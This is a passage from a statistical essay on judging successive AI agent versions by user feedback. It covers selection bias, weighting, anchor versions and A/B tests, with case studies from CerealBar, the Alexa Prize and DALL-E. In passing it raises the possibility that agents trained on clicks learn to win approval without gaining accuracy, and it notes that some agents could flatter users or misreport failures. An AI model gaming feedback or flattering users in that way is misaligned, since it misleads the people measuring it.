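User adaptation is not always this large. Chen and colleagues also redeployed their first agent in the sixth and final round, and its success rate was 33%, compared with 31% at the start. Their players had changed too, using fewer words and shorter descriptions. But the experimenters chose which pictures those players described, whereas a CerealBar leader chooses what to delegate. Perhaps people help an agent more by giving it easier work than by wording the same work differently, but two studies of different games are too few to settle this.

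Suhr and Artzi report accuracy and game scores from the redeployment, but not the rates of good and bad marks, the reboot rate or the survey answers. The feedback trends therefore have no comparable control, and we can't tell how much of the rise from 44.9% to 60.3% would have happened with an unchanged agent. Changes in the players accounted for a fifth of the gain in accuracy, but their share of this rise may be different. Players could have got into the habit of clicking more, which would raise the rate. Or, after many games with better versions, they could have found the first version exasperating and marked it more harshly than before.

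### Five agents at the same time

The second experiment fills part of this gap because it compared feedback on different agents over the same period. It ran for five rounds, with 200 games per agent in each round. Each player interacted with the agents in their own random order.

The reference agent learned as in the main experiment, with good and bad marks spread back to earlier unmarked actions. A second agent learned only from the actions that players had marked. It learned slightly more slowly, reaching 78.1% accuracy in the third round compared with 80.3% for the reference agent, and then caught up.

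A third agent learned from good marks only. By the fourth round its accuracy was 76.8%, against 81.0% for the reference agent, and it got fewer good marks, more bad marks and more reboots. This is better evidence than the eleven-round trend that the buttons tracked accuracy, because the same people were using both agents at the same time. They noticed a difference of about four points without being told about it.

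A fourth agent never learned from feedback. After each round, the researchers instead trained it on more games between people, until they ran out of these games after three rounds. Its accuracy and feedback changed in much the same way as those of the agents trained on clicks. If training on clicks had mainly taught those agents to attract good marks, their feedback should have become better than the fourth agent's without a matching gain in accuracy. However, three rounds may be too few for that to happen, and this agent had few ways to win approval except by collecting the right cards.

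The fifth agent began with about a quarter of the usual training data. In the first round it followed 34.8% of instructions correctly, and players rated 2% of its games positively. After four rounds of retraining its accuracy rose to 64.2%, a much bigger gain than any in the main experiment.

A rating of the whole game is a poor measure of an agent this weak. At 2%, the rating can hardly fall, and an agent can improve considerably while most games still go badly. Marks on single actions remain informative because even a hopeless game usually contains a few sensible moves. The 2% may also be unusually low because players in the first round alternated between this agent and one that was right twice as often.

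### Why the players had reason to be honest

Players in CerealBar wanted the same thing as the people measuring the agent. They earned a bonus for each point, and the bonus per point grew with the score, so they made more money with a more capable agent. They also knew that the researchers would use their feedback to train later versions, so praising a bad move would make their future partners worse.

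The leaders could also see what they were rating, because a leader has the whole map and watches the agent walk to the right card or the wrong one. A person who asks a chatbot about tax law usually can't tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct. The CerealBar agent also can't speak, so it can't flatter the leader or describe a failed task as a success.

The players also weren't typical of people who try a new product. They had passed a tutorial and a quiz, and earned an average of $21.85 an hour. Of the 108 who qualified, 65 reached and kept expert status, which paid a 50% higher bonus per game. To become an expert, a player had to score in at least two games and give feedback on more than 75% of instructions. Anyone who fell below that feedback rate for two rounds went back to the novice pool.

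This rule avoids the usual problem of hearing mainly from delighted or furious users. But it pays people for clicking, whether or not they click accurately. A player could meet the quota by pressing the good button once per instruction while barely watching. The rule also encouraged players to mark more as they learned how the pay worked, which may be one reason the share of marked actions rose from 55% to 65%.

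## Correcting for who gives feedback

Suhr and Artzi paid their players to give feedback. Most products can't do that, and get feedback on a few percent of interactions at best. The share of that feedback that is positive therefore depends on which users respond as well as on what users think.

Suppose a share *s* of users is satisfied. Satisfied users give a thumbs up at rate *a*, dissatisfied users give a thumbs down at rate *b*, and nobody presses the wrong button. Then

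positivity rate = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Suppose a product satisfies 80% of its users, and 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied ones click a feedback button. Out of 10,000 interactions, it gets 160 thumbs up and 120 thumbs down, so positivity is 57%. A designer then moves the buttons from a menu to just below the answer. Dissatisfied users were already looking for the buttons, so their rate stays the same, but the rate for satisfied users doubles to 4%. The product now gets 320 thumbs up and 120 thumbs down. Positivity rises to 73%, although users are no more satisfied than before.

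Real designs differ in ways that could have the same effect as this invented example. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a project by Alisa Frik and colleagues with eBay, all 13 people who tested a prototype noticed thumbs icons below the AI's output, but some missed those laid over a picture. Of the 40 products the project also reviewed, the 32 that collected feedback nearly always asked for complaints, but asked for praise much less often or in less detail. Some asked for both on the web but only for complaints on phones. Positivity for such a product would fall as its users moved to phones.

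The formula is easier to use for trends when written with odds. If *p* is the positivity rate,

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *s* / (1 − *s*) × *a* / *b*

So a team comparing two versions needs the ratio *a*/*b* to stay the same, but satisfied and dissatisfied users don't have to respond equally often. If the ratio holds, a rise in positivity means a rise in satisfaction, though usually of a different size. When dissatisfied users are three times as likely to click, a rise in positivity from 75% to 80% corresponds to a rise in satisfaction from 90% to about 92%. But positivity would rise by the same five points with no change in satisfaction if *a*/*b* grew by a third, for example if satisfied users went from clicking 2% of the time to 2.7% and *b* stayed the same.

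### What a 3% response rate can establish

Suppose users rate 3% of interactions, and 75% of those ratings are positive. The team knows that 2.25% of interactions went well and 0.75% went badly. It knows nothing about the other 97%, so true satisfaction could be anywhere from about 2% to 99%. In general, if *r* is the response rate and *p* is the share of ratings that are positive, true satisfaction lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*).

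Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, derive the equivalent range for star ratings, a result they credit to the economist Charles Manski. If 5% of users respond and give an average of four stars out of five, the true average lies between 1.15 and 4.95. They prove that nobody can narrow this range without more information or an assumption about the users who didn't respond. Collecting more ratings at the same response rate doesn't narrow it.

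Silent users are unlikely to all be dissatisfied, so a team can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much response rates differ. If dissatisfied users are between half as likely and four times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones, then 75% positive ratings imply that between 60% and 92% of users are satisfied. The team can publish that range along with the assumption, and readers who find the assumption too generous can substitute their own.

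### Which users respond

Most of the older evidence comes from online shopping. Products on sites such as Amazon tend to have many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between, so a bar chart of the scores looks like a letter J. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016) covers 238,809 reviews from four retailers and separates customers who wrote unprompted from those prompted by email. The unprompted reviews had the J shape.

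*Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) summarizes two explanations from earlier research. People with middling experiences seldom write reviews, which reduces the share of middling ratings, and people mostly buy things they expect to like, which increases the share of high ones. Both probably apply to AI agents, since a passable answer gives users little reason to rate it, and people who dislike an agent stop using it. Better sampling of sessions won't recover the opinions of people who have left. The comparison with reviews is limited, though, because reviewers write for the public and can see what others wrote, while people rating a chatbot usually do neither.

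BlenderBot 3 is an early public example with a chatbot. Meta put it on a website in 2022 in two sizes, with 3 billion and 175 billion parameters. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports how often visitors liked its messages and how often they disliked them for each of several reasons. Adding up the dislikes across reasons gives the following totals.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
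|---|---|---|
| Messages | 15,088 | 9,197 |
| Liked | 3.41% | 4.0% |
| Disliked | 3.16% | 2.99% |
| Positivity rate | 52% | 57% |

The gap is poor evidence that visitors preferred the larger model, even though chance alone would produce one this large less than one time in twenty if every mark came from a different person. Shuster and colleagues collected the two sets at different times and warn that the sets may not be comparable. With 93% of messages unmarked, a slightly different mix of visitors could easily account for the five-point difference.

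They also had crowdworkers judge a sample of the smaller model's messages that visitors had liked or disliked. The workers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. Three workers judged each message, and it counted as disliked if any of them disliked it. This rule makes visitors' likes look less reliable and their dislikes more reliable. If the workers' judgments were independent, a single worker would have disliked only about 41% of the messages that visitors disliked, and 11% of those they liked. Independence is unlikely, since a nonsensical message would put off all three workers, so the true figure for dislikes is probably higher than 41%. The clicks were still informative, but another reader wouldn't have made many of them.

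More recent studies disagree about whether raters tend to be satisfied or dissatisfied. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, assume that dissatisfied users click more, and cite a deployment where feedback implied a quality of 34% when the true figure was 83%. Their only source for those numbers is an earlier publication that Morandi co-wrote.

By contrast, two studies of customer support suggest that satisfied customers are more likely to leave ratings. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, used a language model to score customer satisfaction in 8,880 chats and phone calls, 537 of which customers had rated. The rated sessions averaged 3.62 out of five, compared with 2.91 for all sessions. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), a study of 70,000 support conversations, also found that customers who left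 ratings were somewhat more positive than those who didn't, had slightly longer conversations, and used email more.

Hong and Potteiger's gap deserves some caution. They work for a company that sells this kind of analysis, and they could check the model only against customers who had left a rating. The model was off by two or more points in about a fifth of those chats. Most of the ratings also came from chat, while the full set included calls. Still, the direction of the gap is plausible, because a survey at the end of a support chat misses customers who have already given up. A thumbs-down button, by contrast, is available as soon as an answer annoys someone, so the same company could hear too much from unhappy users through one channel and too little through another.

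Regular users seem to be overrepresented too. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in 2023 and found that daily users were more likely to have given thumbs feedback, though the association was weak. Among the 78 who hadn't given any feedback through the interface, the most common reason was not knowing that they could. In the full sample, 76% had used the thumbs, but this is weak evidence of how common thumbs feedback is, because Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly from enthusiast forums and screened some participants for having given feedback. Anthropic likewise cautions in *Who's in Charge?* that its thumbs data differ from ordinary traffic.

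Users give feedback in their own messages at partly different moments from when they give ratings. Of the roughly 200 turns that Google developers rated in Nam and colleagues' study, only 32 also drew a message that the language model classified as positive or negative. Researchers disagree about how much to trust such messages. Liu and colleagues trained models on them, saw gains on one benchmark but none on a harder one, and concluded that the signal is noisy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blamed much of the problem on automatic judges, which often failed to recognize that an answer had fixed the user's complaint and preferred changes of style. Both groups were testing feedback as a way to improve answers. When feedback is used to track quality across deployments, steady noise matters less than a change in which users give it.

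### Asking a random sample

The best remedy is to pick sessions at random, ask those users for a rating, and treat their answers as a separate measure from the feedback users volunteer through the ordinary buttons. Research on reviews offers some support for this. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) cites a study which found that soliciting reviews made extreme scores less dominant and the reviews more representative.

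Users may not answer even when asked. OpenHands asked after every command and got ratings for only about 5% of interactions. It is usually better to ask fewer people and try harder to get replies. If a team asks in 2,000 sessions, gets 800 answers and finds that 75% are positive, true satisfaction lies between 30% and 90% before allowing for chance. That range is still wide, but it is much narrower than 2% to 99%, and the team can follow up with the 60% of users who didn't answer.

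The software has to choose which sessions get a feedback request without regard to how those sessions go. If the request appears only when the agent completes a task, people who gave up halfway never see it, and a version that makes more people give up may score better.

The team should also report the response rate next to the score. In the example of the moved buttons, the response rate rose from 2.8% to 4.4%, a clear warning that the two positivity rates weren't comparable. The number of thumbs down is also informative, because it would probably have fallen if satisfaction had really risen by 16 points, and it didn't.

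A steady response rate is only weak evidence that ratings are comparable across deployments, because changes in how often satisfied and dissatisfied users give feedback can cancel out. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied in both deployments, but the share of satisfied users who give feedback rises from 2% to 2.5%, while the share of dissatisfied users who do so falls from 6% to 4%. The overall response rate stays at 2.8%, but the share of feedback that is positive rises from 57% to 71%. Breaking the response rate down by device, kind of request and length of use may reveal some of these shifts, but not one that happens equally in every group.

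### Weighting the answers

If some kinds of users respond less than others, the team can make each of their answers count for more. This is *inverse probability weighting*. Let *yᵢ* be 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, and let *eᵢ* be the probability that an interaction of that kind gets a mark. Then

estimated satisfaction = Σ(*yᵢ* / *eᵢ*) / Σ(1 / *eᵢ*)

with both sums taken over the marked interactions.

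Suppose daily users account for 6,000 interactions and mark 5% of them, giving 300 marks, of which 80% are positive. Occasional users account for 4,000 interactions and mark 1% of them, giving 40 marks, of which half are positive. The raw positivity rate is 76%. Weighting counts each daily user's mark as 20 interactions and each occasional user's mark as 100, which lowers the estimate to 68%. Because 40 marks now determine two-fifths of the result, the margin of error grows from about 4.5 percentage points either way to about 7.

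The team usually has to estimate *e* from past response rates, but it knows part of *e* exactly if it chose whom to ask. For example, to get enough answers about law, it might ask for feedback on 10% of legal questions and 1% of everything else. It then has to weight the answers by 10 and 100 respectively. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system for checking the quality of online content that passes low-risk items automatically. People audit a sample of these items, each selected with a recorded probability *q*, and each audited item counts 1/*q* times in the estimate of how many bad ones got through.

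Weighting works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within each group are equally likely to respond. It fails in the example of the moved buttons because all the interactions look alike to the team and get the same weight, so the weighted rates are still 57% and 73%.

Morandi and Viswanathan simulated how far off ratings can be when only some users give them. They started with about 10,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored, and counted 62.5% of them as satisfactory. When the chance of a response depended only on the topic, the raw satisfaction rate was only 2.5 points off, and weighting by topic brought it within 0.2 points of the true rate. When they made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond, with the factor varying by topic, the raw rate fell to 26%, which was 36 points too low. Weighting by topic raised it to 38%, still 25 points too low.

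No formula can solve this problem from the clicks alone, because for each topic the team has two numbers, the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down, but three unknowns, *s*, *a* and *b*. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong describe the same problem with star ratings, where estimating how likely a two-star customer is to respond would require knowing how many silent customers would have given two stars. *FLOSS* (2025), which uses weighting to train models when some users opt out of sharing data, also says that unbiased estimates are impossible in this situation without assumptions.

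Morandi and Viswanathan supply the missing information as a prior belief that dissatisfied users are around two and a half times as likely to respond. Their estimate then rises to 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72%. That interval is 34 points wide, so it is not much use for judging a five-point rise. Intervals made this way contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the simulation, but the prior was close to the typical factor of about three that they had built in. When they removed the effect of dissatisfaction, the method was off by 12.5 points, and leaving the estimate uncorrected would have been better. For a support desk like the one Hong and Potteiger studied, this kind of prior would push the estimate in the wrong direction.

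Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong get their extra information from transcripts, which exist for silent users too. A language model predicts from each conversation whether the user was satisfied. Its predictions can be inaccurate, as long as its error rates are the same for silent users as for users with the same opinion who left a rating. Suppose it predicts "satisfied" for 90% of users who gave a thumbs up, 30% of those who gave a thumbs down, and 78% of silent users. If *s* is the share of silent users who were satisfied, then 0.9*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) = 0.78, so *s* is 80%. With five-star ratings, the method usually gives a range instead of a single number. In tests on real customer-service dialogues with simulated missing ratings, the ranges were about 89% narrower than without the transcripts.

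This method assumes that users with the same opinion write similarly whether they click a rating or stay silent, which may well be false. People who bother to click thumbs down may also complain more openly in the chat, making their dissatisfaction easier for the model to detect. If the model predicted "satisfied" for half of the silent dissatisfied users instead of 30%, the same calculation would put satisfaction at 87% when it was really 80%. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong tested the assumption on their data and found that, once they knew a customer's rating, the model's predictions helped little or not at all to identify who had responded. A team would need to repeat that test with its own users, which requires ratings from some people who would normally stay silent.

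### Going back to the silent users

To get those ratings, the team can draw a random sample of unrated interactions and contact the users, perhaps by email or with the offer of a small payment. Suppose users rated 3% of interactions, 75% of those ratings were positive, and the team follows up on 500 of the rest. If 300 people reply and 85% of them were satisfied, the combined estimate is 0.03 × 75% + 0.97 × 85%, or about 85%. The figure could be anywhere from 52% to 91%, depending on how many of the 200 who never replied were satisfied.

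The follow-up also gives estimates of *a* and *b*. Here satisfied users clicked about 2.7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 4.9%. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest measuring these response habits once and reusing them for as long as the buttons stay the same. That seems optimistic, because the users may change even if the buttons stay the same. Repeating a small follow-up for each version is safer, and it directly tests whether *a*/*b* has changed, which any trend depends on. Users asked days later may have forgotten the exchange or found out that the answer was wrong, so the delay should be the same each time.

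### Limiting each user's weight

Weighting can give one person a lot of influence. In the earlier example, each mark from an occasional user stood for 100 interactions out of 10,000. If one of those users had left ten marks, their marks would have made up a tenth of the estimate. The simplest way to limit this influence is to average each person's marks first, then average across users. The score then describes the average user instead of the average interaction, and the response probabilities must also be calculated per user. Such a limit also reduces the damage from deliberately false feedback, unless one person runs many accounts.

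A team can also cap the weights, as *PinSieve* does. Capping them at 50 in the same example gives an estimate of 72.5%, about halfway between the raw 76% and the fully weighted 68%. The result is less sensitive to a few marks, but some of the bias returns. The team should fix the cap before anyone sees the scores and publish the unweighted rate alongside the weighted one, so that readers can see how much of a change between versions comes from the weights.

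## Telling a better agent from changed users and tasks

Even if every user left a rating, version 5 could score higher than version 4 without being a better agent. The users, their tasks, or their standards for a thumbs up may have changed.

### What moves ratings when the agent stays the same

Satisfaction ratings can rise simply because unhappy users leave. Suppose 700 of an agent's 1,000 users are satisfied, and half of the other 300 stop using it before the next round. Satisfaction among those who remain is 82%, up from 70%, although nobody has changed their mind. A team can catch this by reporting how many of the previous round's users came back.

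The user population also changes as new people arrive. Amazon promoted the Alexa Prize, its contest for conversational bots, by email, blogs and social media. According to Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018) in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, it timed the campaigns partly to bring in people who didn't know the bots. One team's small trial suggests how much the mix of new and returning users could affect a bot's average rating. When the team's bot chose topics to suit each user, it averaged 4.02 stars from 360 returning users and 3.22 from 2,161 new ones. If returning users' share of the ratings rose from 10% to 40%, the average would rise from 3.30 to 3.54 with no change in the bot.

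It's hard to predict whether such a shift will raise or lower ratings. Without the personal suggestions, new users rated the same bot 3.65 and returning users rated it 2.80, though there were just 52 returning users. In the 2017 contest, Venkatesh and colleagues found that people who had talked to a bot at least twice gave an average rating of 2.8, compared with 3 for all users.

People who keep using an agent learn how to get more out of it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured this with image generators. The researchers gave each of 1,893 people a target picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, and nobody knew which one they had. The DALL-E 3 group's pictures were closer to the target, by 0.0164 on a computed scale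 of similarity. The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, and similarity rose by 0.0084, about half the total gain. The other half came from people writing differently for the better model, including writing prompts that were 24% longer.

The even split is uncertain because the margin of error on the users' half is nearly as large as the estimate itself. But the experiment shows that users can adapt quickly, since the median participant finished in 22 minutes.

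Novelty can also raise ratings for a while, or lower them if people have to relearn how to do things. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) looked for a novelty effect after an online labor market introduced new rating questions. It reports no visible drift in the overall average during the test, but scores from clients who gave at least ten ratings rose gradually, perhaps by a full point after 100 ratings. New clients, who hadn't yet drifted, could keep the average steady while individual raters' habits changed.

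Users' rising expectations, by contrast, tend to lower ratings. In *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023) report that ratings in the 2023 Alexa Prize were lower across the board than in the previous contest, even though teams could now use large language models. They attribute this to the public having encountered other chatbots in the meantime. That's plausible, but the new bots were also slow to reply, and the same paper calls reply speed critical to ratings. Teams were also busy adding pictures and video. Running a bot from the previous contest alongside the new ones could have helped separate these explanations.

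### Higher ratings from people who are no happier

Ratings in several online marketplaces have drifted upward over the years. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a site where employers hire freelancers and rate them from one to five stars. Between early 2007 and May 2016, the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%. The researchers also found rising ratings in four other marketplaces for which they got data.

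Some of the rise could be real, since the site may have improved its search or lost its worst workers. To check, the researchers used an extra question that the site asked employers for several months, with a promise not to show the answers to workers or other employers. These private scores fell while public scores for the same contracts rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave at least four stars in public.

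As another check, the researchers trained a model to predict star ratings from early written comments, then applied it to later comments. The predicted ratings rose, so employers had probably become somewhat happier, but the actual ratings rose much more. By this estimate, more than half of the increase over six years was inflation. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If comments had also become kinder, the true share of inflation was higher.

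Filippas and colleagues think scores rise because raters are reluctant to hurt someone. A bad score makes it harder for a freelancer to get work, and it does more harm as everyone else's scores rise, so raters become less and less willing to give one. They could test this when the site began publishing averages of the private scores without revealing who had given which. Employers had no retaliation to fear, yet the scores started rising immediately, while the tone of written comments changed little.

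Users of an AI agent have much less reason to protect it, so this kind of inflation should be weaker. Filippas and colleagues note that ratings of products and restaurants are more spread out, and they cite a study in which Amazon reviews became more negative over time. For agents, rising expectations seem more likely than inflation in the long run. A team can check for either by training a model on the written comments and ratings from one early round and applying it to the comments from later rounds. If actual ratings move and predicted ratings don't, users have probably changed their standards.

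### Comparing one round with the next

The weakest design is to compare the average rating before an update with the average after it. In the 2017 Alexa Prize, for example, the average across all the bots rose from 2.76 to 3.16. The average for the three finalists rose from 2.77 to 3.35, although any group picked for doing well tends to show a larger rise. The university teams were changing their bots throughout, and those changes probably produced some of the gain, but the two averages can't show how much.

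The system around the bots also changed. Khatri and colleagues report that Alexa's speech recognition made 30% fewer errors in these conversations in 2018 than at the end of the 2017 contest. A bot will get better ratings if it answers the question the user asked, but here that improvement would be due to Amazon's speech engineers.

The average raw rating across all semifinal teams rose from 3.19 in 2018 to 3.47 in 2020. The best seven-day average for any bot fell from 3.71 near the end of the 2020 contest to 3.50 at the start of the 2023 finals. Nobody could tell from these numbers alone whether the 2023 bots were worse or their users were harder to please.

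### Adjusting for the kind of task

If the team knows what users asked for, it can at least compare ratings for similar requests across deployments. In this invented example, users bring an agent both short questions and tasks with several steps.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 800 ratings, 90% positive | 500 ratings, 92% positive |
| Multi-step tasks | 200 ratings, 50% positive | 500 ratings, 56% positive |
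| All ratings | 82% positive | 74% positive |

Ratings improved for both kinds of task, but the overall rating fell by eight points, an example of Simpson's paradox. It fell because multi-step tasks get lower ratings and now make up half of all tasks instead of a fifth. Users may have brought more multi-step tasks because the agent had become better at them.

To remove the effect of the mix, the team applies round 1's proportions to round 2's rates:

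0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 56% = 84.8%

On the old mix, ratings rose by 2.8 points, and the change in the mix lowered the overall rating by 10.8. The team could instead apply round 2's proportions to round 1, which gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% and a gain of four points. The 2.8-point gain describes the work users used to bring, and the four-point gain describes the work they bring now. Either is fine as long as the team chooses before looking at the results.

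Neither figure proves that the agent improved. If every rating came from a different user, the gain of 2.8 points has a margin of error of about three points either way. The team can be confident that the change in mix caused most of the fall, but it needs more ratings to know whether the gain is real.

The adjustment also depends on the categories. If multi-step tasks themselves got harder between rounds, the 56% understates the agent's progress. Finer categories reduce this error but leave fewer ratings in each.

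The team should sort tasks only by what the user asked. Sorting by something the agent did, such as the number of steps it took, would move tasks between categories whenever a new version worked differently. Conversation topics can have the same problem, because bots steer conversations toward what they are good at. In *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Gabriel, Liu and colleagues found that 37% of interactions with the 2018 Alexa Prize winner concerned movies, compared with 5% to 20% for the 2020 finalists, although all of them served the same public. Adjusting for topic would therefore remove part of the difference between the bots along with any difference between their users.

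### Following the same users

Some people give five stars to almost anything. Comparing each user's ratings of two versions removes such differences between people, including those that no category would capture.

Johnston and colleagues did this with a *sign test*. To compare two bots, they kept only the users who had rated both, averaged each user's ratings of each bot, and counted how many users rated the first bot higher. If the bots were equally good, about half should. Suppose 200 users rate the two bots differently and 120 of them prefer the second. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

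The sign test doesn't assume that the step from two stars to three equals the step from four to five, or that a step means the same to everyone. It also makes good use of few ratings. When the ratings one person gives to two versions have a correlation of 0.3, comparing averages within users takes about 30% fewer ratings than comparing separate groups. The sign test doesn't measure the size of the improvement, because it counts a user who moves from three stars to four the same as one who moves from one to five.

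The method suits the Alexa Prize, where several bots ran at once and a user might use them in any order. With successive versions of one agent, everyone uses version 4 before version 5. By the time they rate version 5, they have had more practice, their expectations may have risen, and they have given more ratings, which in the labor market seemed to make people more generous. Users who disliked version 4 enough to leave never rate version 5. Regular users can therefore approve of changes that have driven many others away.

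### Keeping an old version in service

An *anchor version* is an old version that the team keeps running, or brings back, so that it collects ratings in the same weeks as newer versions. Suppose the anchor's positivity was 70% at first and is now 66%, while version 5 gets 71%. The raw trend is a gain of one point, but version 5 is five points ahead of the anchor with today's users.

In 2018, Amazon gave a small amount of traffic to the bot that had won the Alexa Prize in 2017. All three new finalists outscored the old winner, the best of them by more than 5%. Khatri and colleagues report only this relative lead, not the old winner's 2018 user rating. They do quote an average of 3.17 for it from the 2017 finals, but that score came from a panel of judges, according to Amazon's *University of Washington Students Win Inaugural Alexa Prize*.

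The judges' scores show why it helps to run the versions together. A panel gave the 2018 winner 3.1, according to Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize Winner Is the University of California, Davis* (2018), slightly less than a different panel had given the previous year's winner. But users who rated both bots over the same period preferred the new one. Judges and users may have valued different things, or the second panel may have been stricter, and there is no way to tell because the panels were a year apart.

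Amazon kept the 2018 winner running for the 2020 contest as what Gabriel and colleagues call a "reference socialbot". Only three of the five finalists had higher ratings than it over the semifinals. In a full week after the contest closed, it averaged 3.56 stars and the finalists averaged between 3.56 and 3.73, so the best finalist led by 0.17. The top-rated semifinal bot had scored 3.41 in 2018 and 3.70 in 2020, a gain of 0.29. These figures come from different weeks, so the difference between the two gains is only a rough guide, but the raw semifinal comparison may well have overstated the newer bots' improvement.

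Both old winners ran with refreshed data, presumably to keep them from discussing stale news. That was sensible, but it means the anchor was not exactly the old version. Teams with more recent agents also have to choose whether to update the anchor when a search tool or an outside service changes. They should record every repair to the anchor, because each one could raise its score.

The clearest result from an anchor comes from the picture-matching game, where Chen and colleagues' first agent went only from 31% to 33% while the best learning agent gained 51 points. In each round, they deployed the agents at the same time on the same set of games, with random assignment. With roughly 330 games in each sample, chance could move the old agent's two-point difference by about seven points either way. Practice may therefore have helped players do slightly better with the old agent, but by far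 less than 51 points.

Players' instructions became shorter at first but grew longer again in the best learner's later rounds. Chen and colleagues traced this reversal to three unusual workers, who could create an apparent trend because the pool of users was small.

An anchor can miss adaptation that helps only the newer versions, which may have happened in CerealBar. Jahani and colleagues found that prompts written for DALL-E 3 had no clear benefit over prompts written for DALL-E 2 when run on DALL-E 2. If they had given DALL-E 2 back to people who were used to DALL-E 3, its score might have barely changed, and someone could have concluded that users hadn't adapted. Yet adaptation accounted for about half of DALL-E 3's advantage. In the picture-matching game, too, players' new habits may have helped the new agent more than the old one.

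### Assigning users at random

An A/B test between version 4 and version 5 deals with most of these problems at once. The team assigns users to versions at random, so both groups start with about the same mix of newcomers, regulars and people who rate everything highly. Both groups also bring the same kinds of work and see the same news during the test. An anchor can have this advantage too if the team picks its users at random, but testing the current version against its replacement doesn't require running old software or moving users back to a version they had left.

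Assigning each user to one version is better than assigning each conversation separately. Someone who gets version 4 in the morning and version 5 in the afternoon will carry habits from one to the other, and may rate each by comparison with the last. The team should also count everyone it assigned, including people who quit. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but if version 5's unhappiest users quit in the first week, the people still rating it in the second week are no longer comparable with the other group.

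An A/B test measures the whole product, including whatever users learn to do with it. Jahani and colleagues used one for their main comparison, and its result combined the effects of the better model and the better prompts. For a release decision, this combined effect is usually the right thing to measure, since users benefit from both. A team that wants to know how much is due to the model alone can replay old requests on the new version, as Jahani and colleagues also did. Replaying works well for single prompts, but in a conversation it works only up to the agent's first reply, because a real user might have responded differently to the new version.

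Small settings can matter as much as the model. A third group in the experiment used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge, the default at the time. The rewriting eliminated 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, apparently because it added details that users hadn't wanted. A properly run A/B test of DALL-E 3 against DALL-E 2 could therefore have produced very different results depending on whether prompt rewriting was on.

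### How many ratings a comparison needs

Suppose 70% of 1,000 ratings for version 4 are positive, and 72% of 1,000 for version 5. If each comes from a different user, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020

or two percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −2 to +6 points. Version 5 could be slightly worse or a good deal better. This is a common result, and teams often misread it as showing that the versions are equally good.

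Before running a test, the team can work out how many ratings it needs. *Power* is the probability that the test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of ratings per version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With 70% and 72%, *n* is about 8,100. If users rate 3% of interactions, each version needs about 270,000 interactions. Halving the difference to one point roughly quadruples *n*. The team should also fix *n* in advance, because stopping on the first day that the gap looks significant makes false alarms much more common.

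Repeated ratings from the same person add less information than ratings from different people. If each user gives *m* ratings with a correlation of *ρ* between them, the team has to multiply the sample size *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With five ratings per user and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the test needs about 18,000 ratings per version, from 3,600 users. If the team stopped at 8,200 ratings without this correction, its margin of error would be about one and a half times as wide as it thought.

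Uneven groups also require more ratings in total, which matters for anchors because teams rarely want to give many people an old version. If the anchor gets one rating for every nine that the new version gets, detecting the same two-point difference takes about 4,500 ratings for the anchor and 40,000 for the new version, compared with about 16,000 altogether for an even split.

### Why a series of gains may not add up

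If five releases in a row each beat their predecessor by two points in an A/B test, the real gain over the year could be quite different from the ten points they add up to.

Teams release the versions that do well in tests, and some of them score well only by chance. Suppose a team tests ten candidates, none of them better than the current version, with 1,000 ratings on each side. If it releases every candidate that scores higher, it will release about five, with an average apparent gain of 1.6 points. The team will record a total gain of eight points, although the agent hasn't improved. Larger tests reduce this error, and so does repeating the test after the decision.

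Random error also accumulates when gains are added. If each of the five gains has a margin of error of four points, their sum has a margin of about nine, even before accounting for versions that were chosen because they scored well by luck.

Improvements can overlap as well. If version 5 pleases people by giving shorter answers and version 6 by asking fewer questions, both gains may come from many of the same impatient users, in which case the total improvement is less than the sum of the two. A gain also depends on the users and tasks in the test that measured it. A two-point gain measured on short questions in March will be smaller in September if half the traffic has moved to longer tasks.

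Part of each gain may be novelty. A seven-day test, like those Meta ran for its AI characters, can end before the novelty wears off. If every new version gets a one-point lift that fades within a month, adding up the gains from five tests will include five points that have since disappeared.

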